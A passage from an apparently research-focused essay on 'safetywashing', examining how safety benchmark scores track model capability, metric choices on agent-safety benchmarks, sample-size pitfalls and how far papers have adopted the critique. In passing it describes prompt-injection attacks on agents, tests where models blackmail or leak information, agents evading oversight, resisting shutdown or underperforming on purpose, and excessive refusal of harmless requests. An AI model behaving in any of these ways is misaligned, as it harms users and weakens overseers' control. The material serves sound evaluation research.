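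A low correlation with capability is easier to misuse, because it looks like proof that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues say plainly that it isn't, and a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero with each other, as did bias benchmarks. They don't treat this as proof of poor construction, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions. Still, if two bias benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, knowing that neither tracks capability doesn't help readers decide which one to trust.

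A test's format can also produce a low figure. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of whether they ranked models alike than whether both addressed the same concept. The 12 benchmarks behind the study's capability score are all scored by the number of correct answers. A safety benchmark with an AI judge might therefore look independent of capability partly because of how the judge scores responses.

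Strongly negative figures need separate handling. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with the score reversed. Its −87.5% shows that it tracks capability closely, with more capable models scoring as less safe. Ren and colleagues consider it a poor tool for safetywashing because a developer can't make a model look safer on it by making the model more capable. But making the model less capable can raise its score, so an author who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model has to show that the model has kept the rest of its knowledge.

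### The objection about slope

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Suppose the six invented models, in order of capability, score 52, 41, 60, 71, 93 and 82 on one safety test and 90.2, 90.1, 90.3, 90.4, 90.6 and 90.5 on another. Both tests have a capability correlation of 0.886. On the first, capability makes a difference of about 50 points. On the second, it hardly matters, because all six scores fall within half a point of each other, and a training method that added five points would have an effect ten times as large as that range.

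The commenter nostalgebraist raised this problem in response to a diagram in the paper, which warns that a benchmark is open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high slope. The paper's methods section didn't define "slope". If it means the slope of a fitted line, nostalgebraist argued, then it is a confusing partner for correlation, because the two are related:

$$b = r \, \frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

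Here $b$ is the slope, $r$ is the Pearson correlation, and $s_y$ and $s_x$ are the standard deviations of the safety and capability scores. Since $s_x$ is the same for every benchmark, the slope adds only information about how much the safety scores vary. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation alongside the correlation. The alternative was to report only the slope, since a score is useful for safetywashing precisely when it rises a lot with capability.

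adamk, who was speaking only for himself, answered that the authors had concentrated on correlation to have one standard measure for all benchmarks and hadn't thought hard about whether slope would be better. He agreed that variance was the more natural way to put the point. If scores barely differ between strong and weak models, he wrote, targeted safety work will usually produce a much larger change than capability does, so nobody could pass off one as the other. He added that this isn't always true, and that scores can be bunched together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. The study has an example in MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions on which most models scored close to 100%.

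nostalgebraist's suggestion seems right for anyone reporting a result. A slope is in points of the safety score per unit of capability, so readers can compare it with the gain a paper claims, which they can't do with a correlation. The correlation is still worth giving because it indicates how closely models keep to the line. A steep slope through widely scattered points wouldn't predict much about the next model.

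### One model, before and after training

Ren and colleagues recommend that people who introduce a safety evaluation report its capability correlation and try to design benchmarks that don't track capability, so that researchers who compete on them have to make differential progress. They also say that developers should not claim improved safety without making such progress, and should not offer highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of improved safety. adamk and colleagues limit the analysis to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, and exclude diagnostic tests that check whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

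The third recommendation applies to the sample abstract, but a capability correlation isn't enough to show whether the abstract meets it. The abstract compares one model before and after preference tuning. A correlation across other models indicates whether the test is sensitive to capability, but readers also need to know whether this model's capability changed. If it didn't, capability doesn't confound the comparison, even if the test is highly sensitive to it. Similarly, the Brier score is acceptable for comparisons within one model whose accuracy is fixed, though it is misleading across models.

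The answer in *Representation Engineering*, that the underlying model is fixed, doesn't apply to this abstract because direct preference optimisation changes the model's weights. The researchers would have to run the capability benchmarks on the model before and after optimisation. They could then standardise the results with the means and standard deviations of a published set of models and apply that set's benchmark weights to put both versions on the same scale.

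Ren and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the two pieces of information, but a rough estimate of differential safety progress would be

$$\Delta S - b \, \Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety score, $\Delta C$ is the change in the capability score and $b$ is the slope across other models. In the sample abstract, refusals rise by 19 points. Suppose the slope is two points per unit, and that training moves the model's capability score from 1.1 to 1.6. Capability would then account for about one point, leaving 18. By comparison, moving from Llama-2 7B Chat to Llama-3 70B Instruct is a step of 6.4 units on the study's scale. At the same slope, that would be worth about 13 points of refusals.

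The estimate depends on the assumption that training moves a model along the line fitted across different companies' models. Preference tuning might teach a model to refuse without moving it along that line, and shash42's point about safety work applies to the slope as much as to the correlation. The authors should therefore report both changes and the slope, and treat the subtraction only as a guide.

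The proposal leads to different conclusions about the abstract's two results. The 68% preference from an AI judge resembles results from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which also use AI judges. AlpacaEval had a capability correlation of 59.9%. A more capable model would probably win more of these comparisons, so the 68% figure shouldn't appear as evidence of safety. The refusal test looks more like the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, where the correlation among chat models was only −18.2%, so a rise in capability is unlikely to explain the 19 points.

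A more likely one is the excessive caution that Bai and colleagues warned about. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on over-refusal tests, which penalise refusing harmless requests. The capability check can't detect this, so authors should also run an over-refusal test.

All this is more work than a small paper usually does, though less than it used to be. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect their scores, and they have released them. Somebody with a new safety test can now run it on a subset of the same models and compare the results with scores that already exist. If the authors of the sample abstract did so, their conclusion might read:

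> Refusals of harmful requests rose from 71% to 90% after training. Across 20 other chat models, refusal rates on this test had a rank correlation of −0.15 with a capability score built from 12 benchmarks, and fell by 0.4 points per unit of that score. Our model's capability score rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 during training, so general capability is unlikely to explain the rise in refusals. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4% to 11%, so part of the change may be general caution. We do not count the AI judge's preference for the trained model as a safety result.

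## Testing the capability comparison on agent-safety benchmarks in 2026

A different scoring rule or a different set of models could change a capability correlation, and an audit that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 shows by how much. They studied safety benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email accounts, web browsers and banking apps. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can substitute one safety score for another, and they also calculated how closely several of the scores track capability.

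### Four benchmarks and two capability tests

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collects records of agents at work, and the model under test has to decide whether each agent acted safely. The model takes no actions itself. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks for the electrical devices to be turned off, and the agent also turns off the security cameras.

On the other three benchmarks, the model is the agent. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one review is actually an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the same weakness in simulated applications. A program then inspects the inbox or bank account to check whether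 the attacker achieved their goal.

In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user is the one asking for harm, so there is no hidden attacker. For example, the user might ask the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The score is the share of the task's criteria that the agent meets, so an agent that tries to help and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

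Wang and colleagues ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. They got usable results from 21 models on R-Judge, 22 on InjecAgent and 19 on AgentHarm, but only five on AgentDojo. Eighteen models completed all of the first three. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

Their capability measure is much narrower than the 12-benchmark score in *Safetywashing*. It consists of 500 exam questions from MMLU and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. Neither test involves using tools or carrying out a plan, so a model could do well on both and still perform poorly as an agent.

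### Four scores from the same verdicts

The version of R-Judge in the audit has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. A model's verdicts on them can produce several scores. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The official score, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. Across 20 models, these scores had the following rank correlations with the capability tests:

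| R-Judge score | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

The models and their verdicts are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the scoring. Depending on the metric, an author could truthfully report that R-Judge scores correlate strongly with capability or that they hardly do. The contrast doesn't depend on any one developer. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn, the MMLU correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 for balanced accuracy and between 0.04 and 0.32 for specificity.

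Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the fact that balanced accuracy and F1 both include recall. That can't be the full explanation, because recall's own correlation with MMLU was only 0.40. Another likely reason is that models differ in how readily they flag records as unsafe. A model that flags more records gains recall and loses specificity. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, passed only 4% of the safe records, and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it flagged practically all the unsafe ones. Averaging recall and specificity cancels much of this tendency and leaves the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones, which should be better in a more knowledgeable model.

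F1 has a separate problem, which is easy to derive. Let $\pi$ be the share of records that are unsafe, and take a policy of answering "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, because it flags every unsafe record, and its precision is $\pi$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \pi \times 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this comes to 0.690. The policy doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. But five of the 21 audited models had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish the two to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, and its published rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70.

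In the original R-Judge study, Yuan and colleagues compared 11 models with random guessing, which scores 51.3 out of 100, and concluded that only GPT-4o, at 74.5, was clearly better. The next model scored 61.0. Their dataset had the same proportion of unsafe records, so always answering "unsafe" would have come second.

Failed attempts cause a similar problem on benchmarks where the model acts. InjecAgent's main score excludes responses the scorer can't interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gave an interpretable response in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those cases. Counting the uninterpretable responses as safe raises the figure to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks lowers it to 12%. More capable models tended to give more interpretable responses, so the way uninterpretable ones are counted affects how closely the score tracks capability.

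*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents in 700 risky situations, such as meeting a payment page while trying to download a song. An agent could ask the user first (safe), pay without asking (unsafe), or do something irrelevant. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of the cases that could be scored automatically, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0%. General skill with phones had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with taking a relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing safely when the agent did take one. A benchmark that counted only avoided harms would therefore mix good judgement with failure to do anything relevant.

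### Small samples and unusual ones

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that were better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at staying out of harmful tasks. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

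A confidence interval would have been a warning. For a correlation $\rho$ across $n$ models, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

A correlation of −0.64 across seven models has a 95% confidence interval of −0.94 to 0.22. Because that interval includes zero, seven models were too few to establish a trade-off, and the later correlation of +0.02 is not surprising.

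The other reversal in the audit is more troubling. R-Judge specificity had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20, which is well outside the nine-model interval of 0.43 to 0.97. The formula for the interval assumes that the models are a random sample from a larger population, but researchers choose models because they are popular, cheap or easy to access. The first nine were probably unusual in some way. The interval doesn't account for that, so readers also need to know which models a correlation came from.

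Tang and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 is fragile for the same reason. AutoGLM 9B is by far the weakest of their eight agents at ordinary phone tasks, but on the few occasions when it did something relevant, it chose safely two-thirds of the time. Recalculating from the published results without it raises the correlation to 0.71. The distinction between failing and choosing safely still holds, but the claim that skill doesn't predict safe choices depends heavily on this one agent.

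*IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows how to report a small sample honestly. It compared five models' scores on one measure with how intensively their developers had trained them for safety, and found a correlation of 0.10. The paper gives the interval, −0.79 to 0.85, and explains that with five models only a correlation above 0.90 would have been statistically significant. It concludes that the result neither supports a relationship nor rules one out.

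### Capability and misaligned behaviour

The audit also compares capability with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. In one test, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this behaviour, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The interval runs from −0.85 to 0.09, which includes zero. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks. The gap between the two correlations is better established than the −0.44, since it remained when the researchers left out any one model or developer.

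They then added newer models, bringing the total to 40 models from 12 developers, and the correlation between capability and good behaviour shrank to −0.16 (interval −0.54 to 0.22). Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. On a second test, which measured resistance to three published jailbreak prompts, the correlation with capability rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Whether more capable models appear safer could therefore depend on the test and the set of models.

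The picture breaks up further within developers. For the six with at least four models, the correlations between capability and safety were:

| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
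| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |

The average for blackmail and leaks, weighted by the number of models, is −0.14, but it describes none of these developers well. A sample with more OpenAI and Anthropic models would probably have given a higher average. Each developer's own figure is also weak evidence. Mistral's −1.00, for example, comes from four models, which can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in 24.

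Differences between developers are easier to see. Among models with a capability score of around 0.8, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated an effect size for the developer of 0.34 on this test and 0.57 on jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 (no difference between developers) to 1 (complete separation). They warn that this doesn't show the developer is the cause, since exam questions may miss the kind of capability that matters for agents. Still, a model's developer seems to predict its safety at least as well as its exam results do.

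### Newer models and more safety training

Release date raises the same difficulty as developer. In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 made this objection about newer models and safety work, and added that someone could deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with safety interventions in the sample.

A calculation shows how much date could matter. Suppose that capability $C$ and safety $S$ have a correlation of 0.60 across a set of models, and that their correlations with release date $D$ are 0.80 and 0.75. The correlation that remains after adjusting for date is

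$$r_{CS \cdot D} = \frac{r_{CS} - r_{CD}\,r_{SD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CD}^2)(1-r_{SD}^2)}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.75^2)}} = 0$$

Among models of the same age, capability would then have no linear relationship with safety, although 0.60 looks substantial.

In reply, adamk said an earlier draft of *Safetywashing* had used the idea of a "model class", the mix of techniques that produced a model. For example, RLHF might link truthfulness to capability in a way that other training doesn't. He thought the method made most sense when all the models come from one class, or even one family. *Safetywashing* did find differences between base and chat models, but they were smaller and less consistent than expected. He defended correlations across sets that mix model classes as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain in larger models, and said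 researchers should recalculate them as training methods change.

This is a sensible reply, but restricting the comparison to one developer leaves between four and eight models in the audit, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. It also doesn't remove the effect of release date. A developer's more capable models are usually its later ones, so OpenAI's +0.59 could reflect growing capability, better safety training, or both.

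The audit's older and newer models offer a partial test of shash42's explanation. If safety training had improved, adding newer models should raise the correlation, and it did rise, from −0.44 to −0.16. Wang and colleagues checked whether a different mix of developers caused the rise by drawing groups of 21 models that matched the original mix. The median correlation in these groups was −0.17, so the mix alone doesn't explain the rise. But the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the correlation may not have changed at all. The data are consistent with shash42's explanation but don't establish it, and correlations can't settle the question unless developers publish how much safety training each model received.

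### How far to trust the audit

The F1 result is the most certain because it follows from a formula and the proportion of unsafe records. The differences between R-Judge scores are also fairly certain for these 20 models. All the claims about misaligned behaviour are less certain.

Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they can't say how much a second run would differ. To check whether the choice of test items mattered, they compared models' scores on random halves of each benchmark. The halves agreed closely on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but the two blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed less well with each other.

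They call the whole analysis exploratory. They wrote down predictions before each stage, but no independent party recorded the dates, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. Before adding the last group of models, they predicted that the pooled correlation would fall between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. They report that the correlation fell within that range but the interval included −0.44. All five list themselves as independent researchers, and the paper doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed yet.

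The four agent benchmarks also cover only models from 2024 and 2025. Safety rankings of newer models seem to differ across benchmarks just as much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and a test of whether agents break rules to meet targets. GPT-5.4 completed almost none of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm but followed every injected instruction on AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, where four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, this study's four benchmarks scored 0.10. The InjecAgent ranking contributed very little because ten of the models resisted every injection, but the reversals between the other benchmarks are large enough to see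 without statistics.

### What to print beside a correlation

A capability correlation reported without context is barely more informative than the word "aligned". A paper should name each model and its developer, since both reversals in the audit came from a change of models. It should also give the models' release dates and the date of testing, so that readers can judge whether newer safety training might have affected the result. Finally, it should define the metric exactly, including how it treats failed or uninterpretable responses.

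The choice of capability measure matters just as much. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, based on a correlation of about 0.10 between its scores and ratings from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was called at the time. Those ratings come from users' votes between answers, and *Safetywashing* found them only moderately correlated with general capability. *PropensityBench* scores could still correlate more strongly with exam results or with skill at using tools.

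Finally, the correlation needs an interval, along with the range it covers when the author leaves out each developer in turn. The revised abstract gave a correlation of −0.15 across 20 models, for which the approximate interval runs from −0.56 to 0.31. The authors therefore couldn't claim that their refusal test is independent of capability. Their conclusion survives for a different reason, which is that their own model's capability score hardly moved during training. The sentence about the correlation would become:

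> In August 2026, we tested 20 chat models from seven developers, released between March 2025 and June 2026 and listed in the appendix. We measured the share of our 500 harmful requests that each model refused, counting unreadable answers as failures to refuse. This share had a rank correlation of −0.15 (95% interval −0.56 to 0.31) with a capability score built from 12 question-answering benchmarks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values between −0.34 and 0.05. These results do not show that the test is independent of capability, so we rely on the small change in our own model's capability score.

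## How far papers have changed

Testing whether papers have ignored proposals like these requires comparable measurements from at least two dates, and most literature reviews pool several years into one figure. The reviews show that many papers fall well short of the proposals, but they rarely show whether the gap is closing. The clearest trend is for the worse, with developers disclosing less about preference training.

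### "Alignment" in research papers

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined how language processing researchers specify what they are aligning models to. They began with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in the field. A keyword search and a filter to remove unrelated topics left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged 497 of the papers to be about alignment. The review covers the 281 that dealt with text and had a "sociotechnical" focus, meaning they were concerned with which behaviour is socially desirable.

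The annotators labelled each paper with its target, such as reducing toxicity or respecting cultural differences. If the abstract didn't make the target clear, they chose "underspecified", which was the most common label. Some of these papers may well define their target in the body, which the annotators didn't read at this stage, but most readers see alignment claims in the abstract.

Dönmez and Falenska also used software to group the abstracts by topic, which gives a rough picture of what the word refers to:

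| What "alignment" involves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising for preferences | 75 |
| Matching values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring or reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting particular users | 25 |
| Carrying behaviour over between languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in dialogue | 17 |

Preference optimisation is the largest group, with only 27% of the papers. Two papers in this set could both report better alignment even if one had measured stereotypes and the other factual errors. Researchers used the word "values" almost as loosely. Some measured values with surveys from psychology, while others used the word for whatever signal human feedback contained.

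Dönmez and Falenska recommend that authors whose evidence consists of general preferences avoid stronger terms such as "human values" unless they justify the step from preferences to values. This is almost exactly the objection to the sample abstract's conclusion. Papers may still have changed since 2022, because the published analysis doesn't compare earlier papers with later ones. It also covers only sociotechnical papers, which leaves out 216 alignment papers, and a routine paper on a new variant of DPO could easily be among them. The excluded papers may be more precise, since their authors have less reason to mention values.

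### Wording and disclosure by developers

Developers' documents use the word more uniformly. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the published documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including what the developers were aligning the model to, who had chosen those objectives, and how the developers had recruited the people who compared answers. In all six families, the objectives amounted to helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, the three that Anthropic's researchers had proposed in 2021. For half of the families, the documents didn't state who had chosen the objectives.

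Of the developers, only Anthropic and Alibaba claimed to have captured "human values", so the sample abstract's conclusion is not typical of this group. Anthropic wrote that it had aligned Claude 3 and 3.7 with human values, training on principles drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Alibaba's 2024 report on Qwen 2 described post-training as keeping the model's output "in harmony with human values". Its 2025 report on Qwen 3 says instead that preference alignment improves "helpfulness, engagement, and style". The later claim is much narrower and more believable, but it comes from a single developer, and nothing suggests that critics prompted it.

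Disclosure has got worse. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta provided good information about early models, but the quality fell sharply for later ones. The InstructGPT paper, for example, gave the number of labellers, their countries and education, and a link to their instructions. The documents for GPT-4 and its successors added nothing on how OpenAI hired labellers or selected prompts. For Gemma, Chalkidis found no answer to six of the ten questions, although Google's reports on Gemini partly fill the gap. The survey's latest documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2025, didn't explain whether or how the companies had used human comparisons.

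A researcher who called one of these models "preference-tuned" could not say whose preferences were involved. Practice has therefore moved backwards on this part of the first proposal. The grades are one person's judgement, and company reports are not the same as academic papers. But many academic papers build on these companies' models, and researchers can't report what the developers have withheld.

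Neither review counts how often authors write "aligned" as against "preference-tuned" or "post-trained", so neither can show whether the narrower terms are gaining ground.

### Validity checks in safety benchmarks

Reviews of benchmarks give a better idea of how often researchers check that a test measures what they say it does. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues recruited 29 experts to assess 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its intended subject. About 78% defined that subject, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The reviewers often found contested definitions in alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure properties like harmlessness. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

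The review's closest question to a capability control was whether papers compared their results with benchmarks of *similar* properties, and 35.2% did. Social scientists call this a check of convergent validity. A capability correlation instead checks discriminant validity, which is whether a score differs from something it isn't supposed to measure. A benchmark can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, two truthfulness tests might agree closely because both mostly measure general knowledge.

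Bean and colleagues do recommend something close to the second check. If a test requires general knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, they advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. But the papers they reviewed all date from 2024 or earlier, and *Safetywashing* only appeared in July 2024, so their percentages are best treated as a baseline from before the critique could have had much effect.

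In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases passed or failed, and 68% tested only single exchanges. Just 38% based their definitions or measurements on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

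Almost all the benchmarks (94%) came with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Few authors repeated their runs or varied their prompts. Counting papers that acknowledge a problem can therefore overstate how many deal with it, and this is likely true of safetywashing too.

A worked example from the review illustrates what a pass rate can leave out. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use:

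$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful content and 84.8% of those for sexual content, which looks like a modest difference. But the first kind made up 0.14% of a large sample of real chatbot requests and the second 5.93%. The formula gives exposures of about 0.007% and 0.9%, so the second is roughly 130 times the first. (The review prints 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

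Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks for which risks they cover, how they quantify risk, and how their measurements connect to the world. None of these categories covers whether a score tracks general capability. Yu and colleagues also ask readers to treat their counts as indicating trends, not as precise measurements.

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety from April 2023 to March 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. Of these, 24 measured only safety, 12 reported safety and usefulness separately, three combined them in one score, and one tested for over-refusal.

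Combined scores control for capability in a limited way. ST-WebAgentBench, for instance, gives credit for a web task only if the agent completes it without breaking a policy, so an agent that does nothing, or is too incompetent to break a policy, can't score well. The score doesn't show whether a more capable model would score higher, but one probably would if completion counts towards the score.

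The catalogue proposes eight items that every new benchmark paper should report, and the last is the correlation with capability benchmarks. Li and colleagues don't count how many of the 40 already report it.

The BBQ bias test allows a rough comparison between two dates. Two years after *Safetywashing* objected to Google DeepMind's use of BBQ accuracy, Desai and colleagues found that developers often still relied on accuracy, although BBQ also has a separate bias score. The critique seems to have had little effect on how companies report BBQ results, but this is only one test.

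### Five recent benchmarks

The five safety benchmarks below, all published since August 2024, illustrate what partial adoption looks like, but they are not a survey.

*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closest to the recommendation. It correlates its results with LMArena ratings, which is the right kind of check, though users' votes are a rather weak measure of capability.

In their phone-agent benchmark, Tang and colleagues (2026) also report a correlation, in this case between skill at ordinary phone tasks and choosing safely. Phone skill is narrower than a general capability score, but it is arguably a better measure for this purpose, because exam results are weak evidence of whether an agent can navigate a payment screen.

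Two more benchmarks show whether scores tend to improve or worsen with capability. AgentMisalignment (2025) tests whether agents avoid oversight, resist shutdown or deliberately underperform. According to Li and colleagues, more capable agents were more misaligned on average. In BAD-ACTS (2025), a compromised agent tries to manipulate others into harmful actions, and larger models were often more vulnerable. A developer would struggle to use either benchmark for safetywashing, since scaling up a model tends to worsen its result. But this trend alone doesn't show how closely the scores follow capability, or how much that depends on the choice of models.

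The published results for the fifth benchmark don't include a correlation with capability, which would have been nearly worthless with only three models. Yu and colleagues built the benchmark to demonstrate their own recommendations, and tested three chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though each model's responses fell below the "good" threshold in 12.5% of cases. Most of the difference comes from the number of users, because the estimate assumes that 59% of the relevant teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The estimate is useful to a public-health agency, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a comparison of the models' safety.

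Two of the five clearly give a correlation with some measure of capability. Even if the five were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95% interval for the share of all new safety benchmarks that do so would run from 5% to 85%.

### Citing the critique and following it

Researchers cite papers for many reasons, so counting citations of *Safetywashing* would be a simpler but less reliable way to measure change. In the agent-safety catalogue, for example, Li and colleagues cite the study when they warn of "safetywashing through capability suppression", in which a model looks safer because it has become less able or less willing to do anything. The term originally meant passing off *gains* in capability as safety. Extending it is reasonable, since both mistakes confuse a change in capability with a change in safety, but the citation then supports a different check, an over-refusal test, which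 would catch a suppressed model that a capability correlation might miss.

The paper cites the critique, adapts its vocabulary and proposes a reporting standard that matches its main recommendation. However, the paper's own four-benchmark comparison includes no correlation with a capability score. The experiment was designed to find out whether safety rankings agree, so the omission isn't hypocritical, but it shows that citing a critique is weak evidence of following its recommendations.

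Desai and colleagues extended the method to 56 benchmarks. Their results could also support a benchmark's validity. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. An outside check like this gives readers the information they need even if the benchmark's creators never provided it, but it usually arrives after other papers have used the scores to support their claims.

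### The count that would measure uptake

For vocabulary, the best starting point would be papers that train a model on comparisons, since the term "preference-tuned" could apply to those models. Two people would read each abstract and record whether its claim about the model concerns method, behaviour, intent or values. They would then record which of these claims the experiments support. The measure of uptake would be the share of each year's papers that claim more than their experiments support. Dönmez and Falenska have released their corpus and the code that built it, which would save much of the work of finding papers.

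Counting words alone would give a misleading measure of how far papers have changed. The paper by Karouzos and colleagues, for example, uses both "preference tuning" and "aligns", so it would count as evidence both for and against change. "Post-trained" also covers training with automatic checks on mathematics and code, so the term could spread because methods have changed, even if authors are no more careful about what they claim.

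For measurement, the coders would take safety benchmarks from before and after August 2024 and answer four questions about each:

1. Does the paper cite the safetywashing critique?
2. Does it discuss capability as a possible explanation for its scores?
3. Does it report a correlation with a named capability measure?
4. Does it limit its safety claims accordingly?

The coders should date each benchmark by its first public version, because a paper can appear at a conference a year after its authors finished the experiments. They should leave out tests for dangerous capability thresholds, which the recommendation doesn't cover, and list separately the papers that tested only a few models.

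The count would need to be fairly large. Suppose the share of papers that report a correlation rose from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level, the number of papers needed from each period is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% would take about 140 papers from each period, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430. Even if split equally between the two periods, the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed would provide only 105 for each, too few to detect either rise.

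The coders would also have to agree with each other. When Bean and colleagues had two experts assess the same 46 papers, the experts' average agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coders should easily agree on whether a paper prints a correlation, but they will disagree more often about whether its claims go beyond its evidence, so they should settle their definitions on a trial set first.

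A smaller comparison is possible now because Li and colleagues have published the year of each benchmark in their catalogue and a code for how it handles usefulness. Anyone could use these data to check whether the share of benchmarks that measure only safety has fallen since 2024, although with 40 benchmarks only a very large change would be distinguishable from chance.

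## Why the criticism has changed practice so little

Critics attribute the slow change to incentives that reward broad claims. A company that calls its model aligned looks responsible, a researcher who presents a paper as safety work can apply for safety funding, and neither is likely to lose much if the experiments support only a weaker claim. This may well be true, but more mundane explanations would fit the evidence about as well. Perhaps nobody checks the claims, the extra experiments cost too much, or researchers use "alignment" because people search for that word. Some researchers also disagree with the criticism itself.

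### Who gains from a broad claim

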